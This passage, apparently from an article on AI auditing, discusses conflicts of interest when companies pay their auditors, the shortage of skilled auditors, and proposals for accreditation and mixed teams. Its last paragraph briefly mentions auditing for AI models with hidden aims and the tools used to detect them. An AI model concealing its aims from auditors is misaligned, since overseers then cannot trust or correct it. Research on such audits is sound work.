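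If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, limits on shopping around for a favourable auditor, and research into other ways to pay auditors. Kahn writes that insurers, investors and large customers could also demand audits, which would at least give the company a reason to want an audit that outsiders believe.

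The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance skills, and that the companies under audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Miles Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. He and his colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a separate body to oversee them.

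Mixed teams would spread scarce expertise further, but they wouldn't increase the number of people who can tell a hidden aim from an ordinary error. Automated investigators could do some of the searching, though AuditBench suggests that they still need someone to choose the tools, notice when a tool is misleading them and interpret the evidence.
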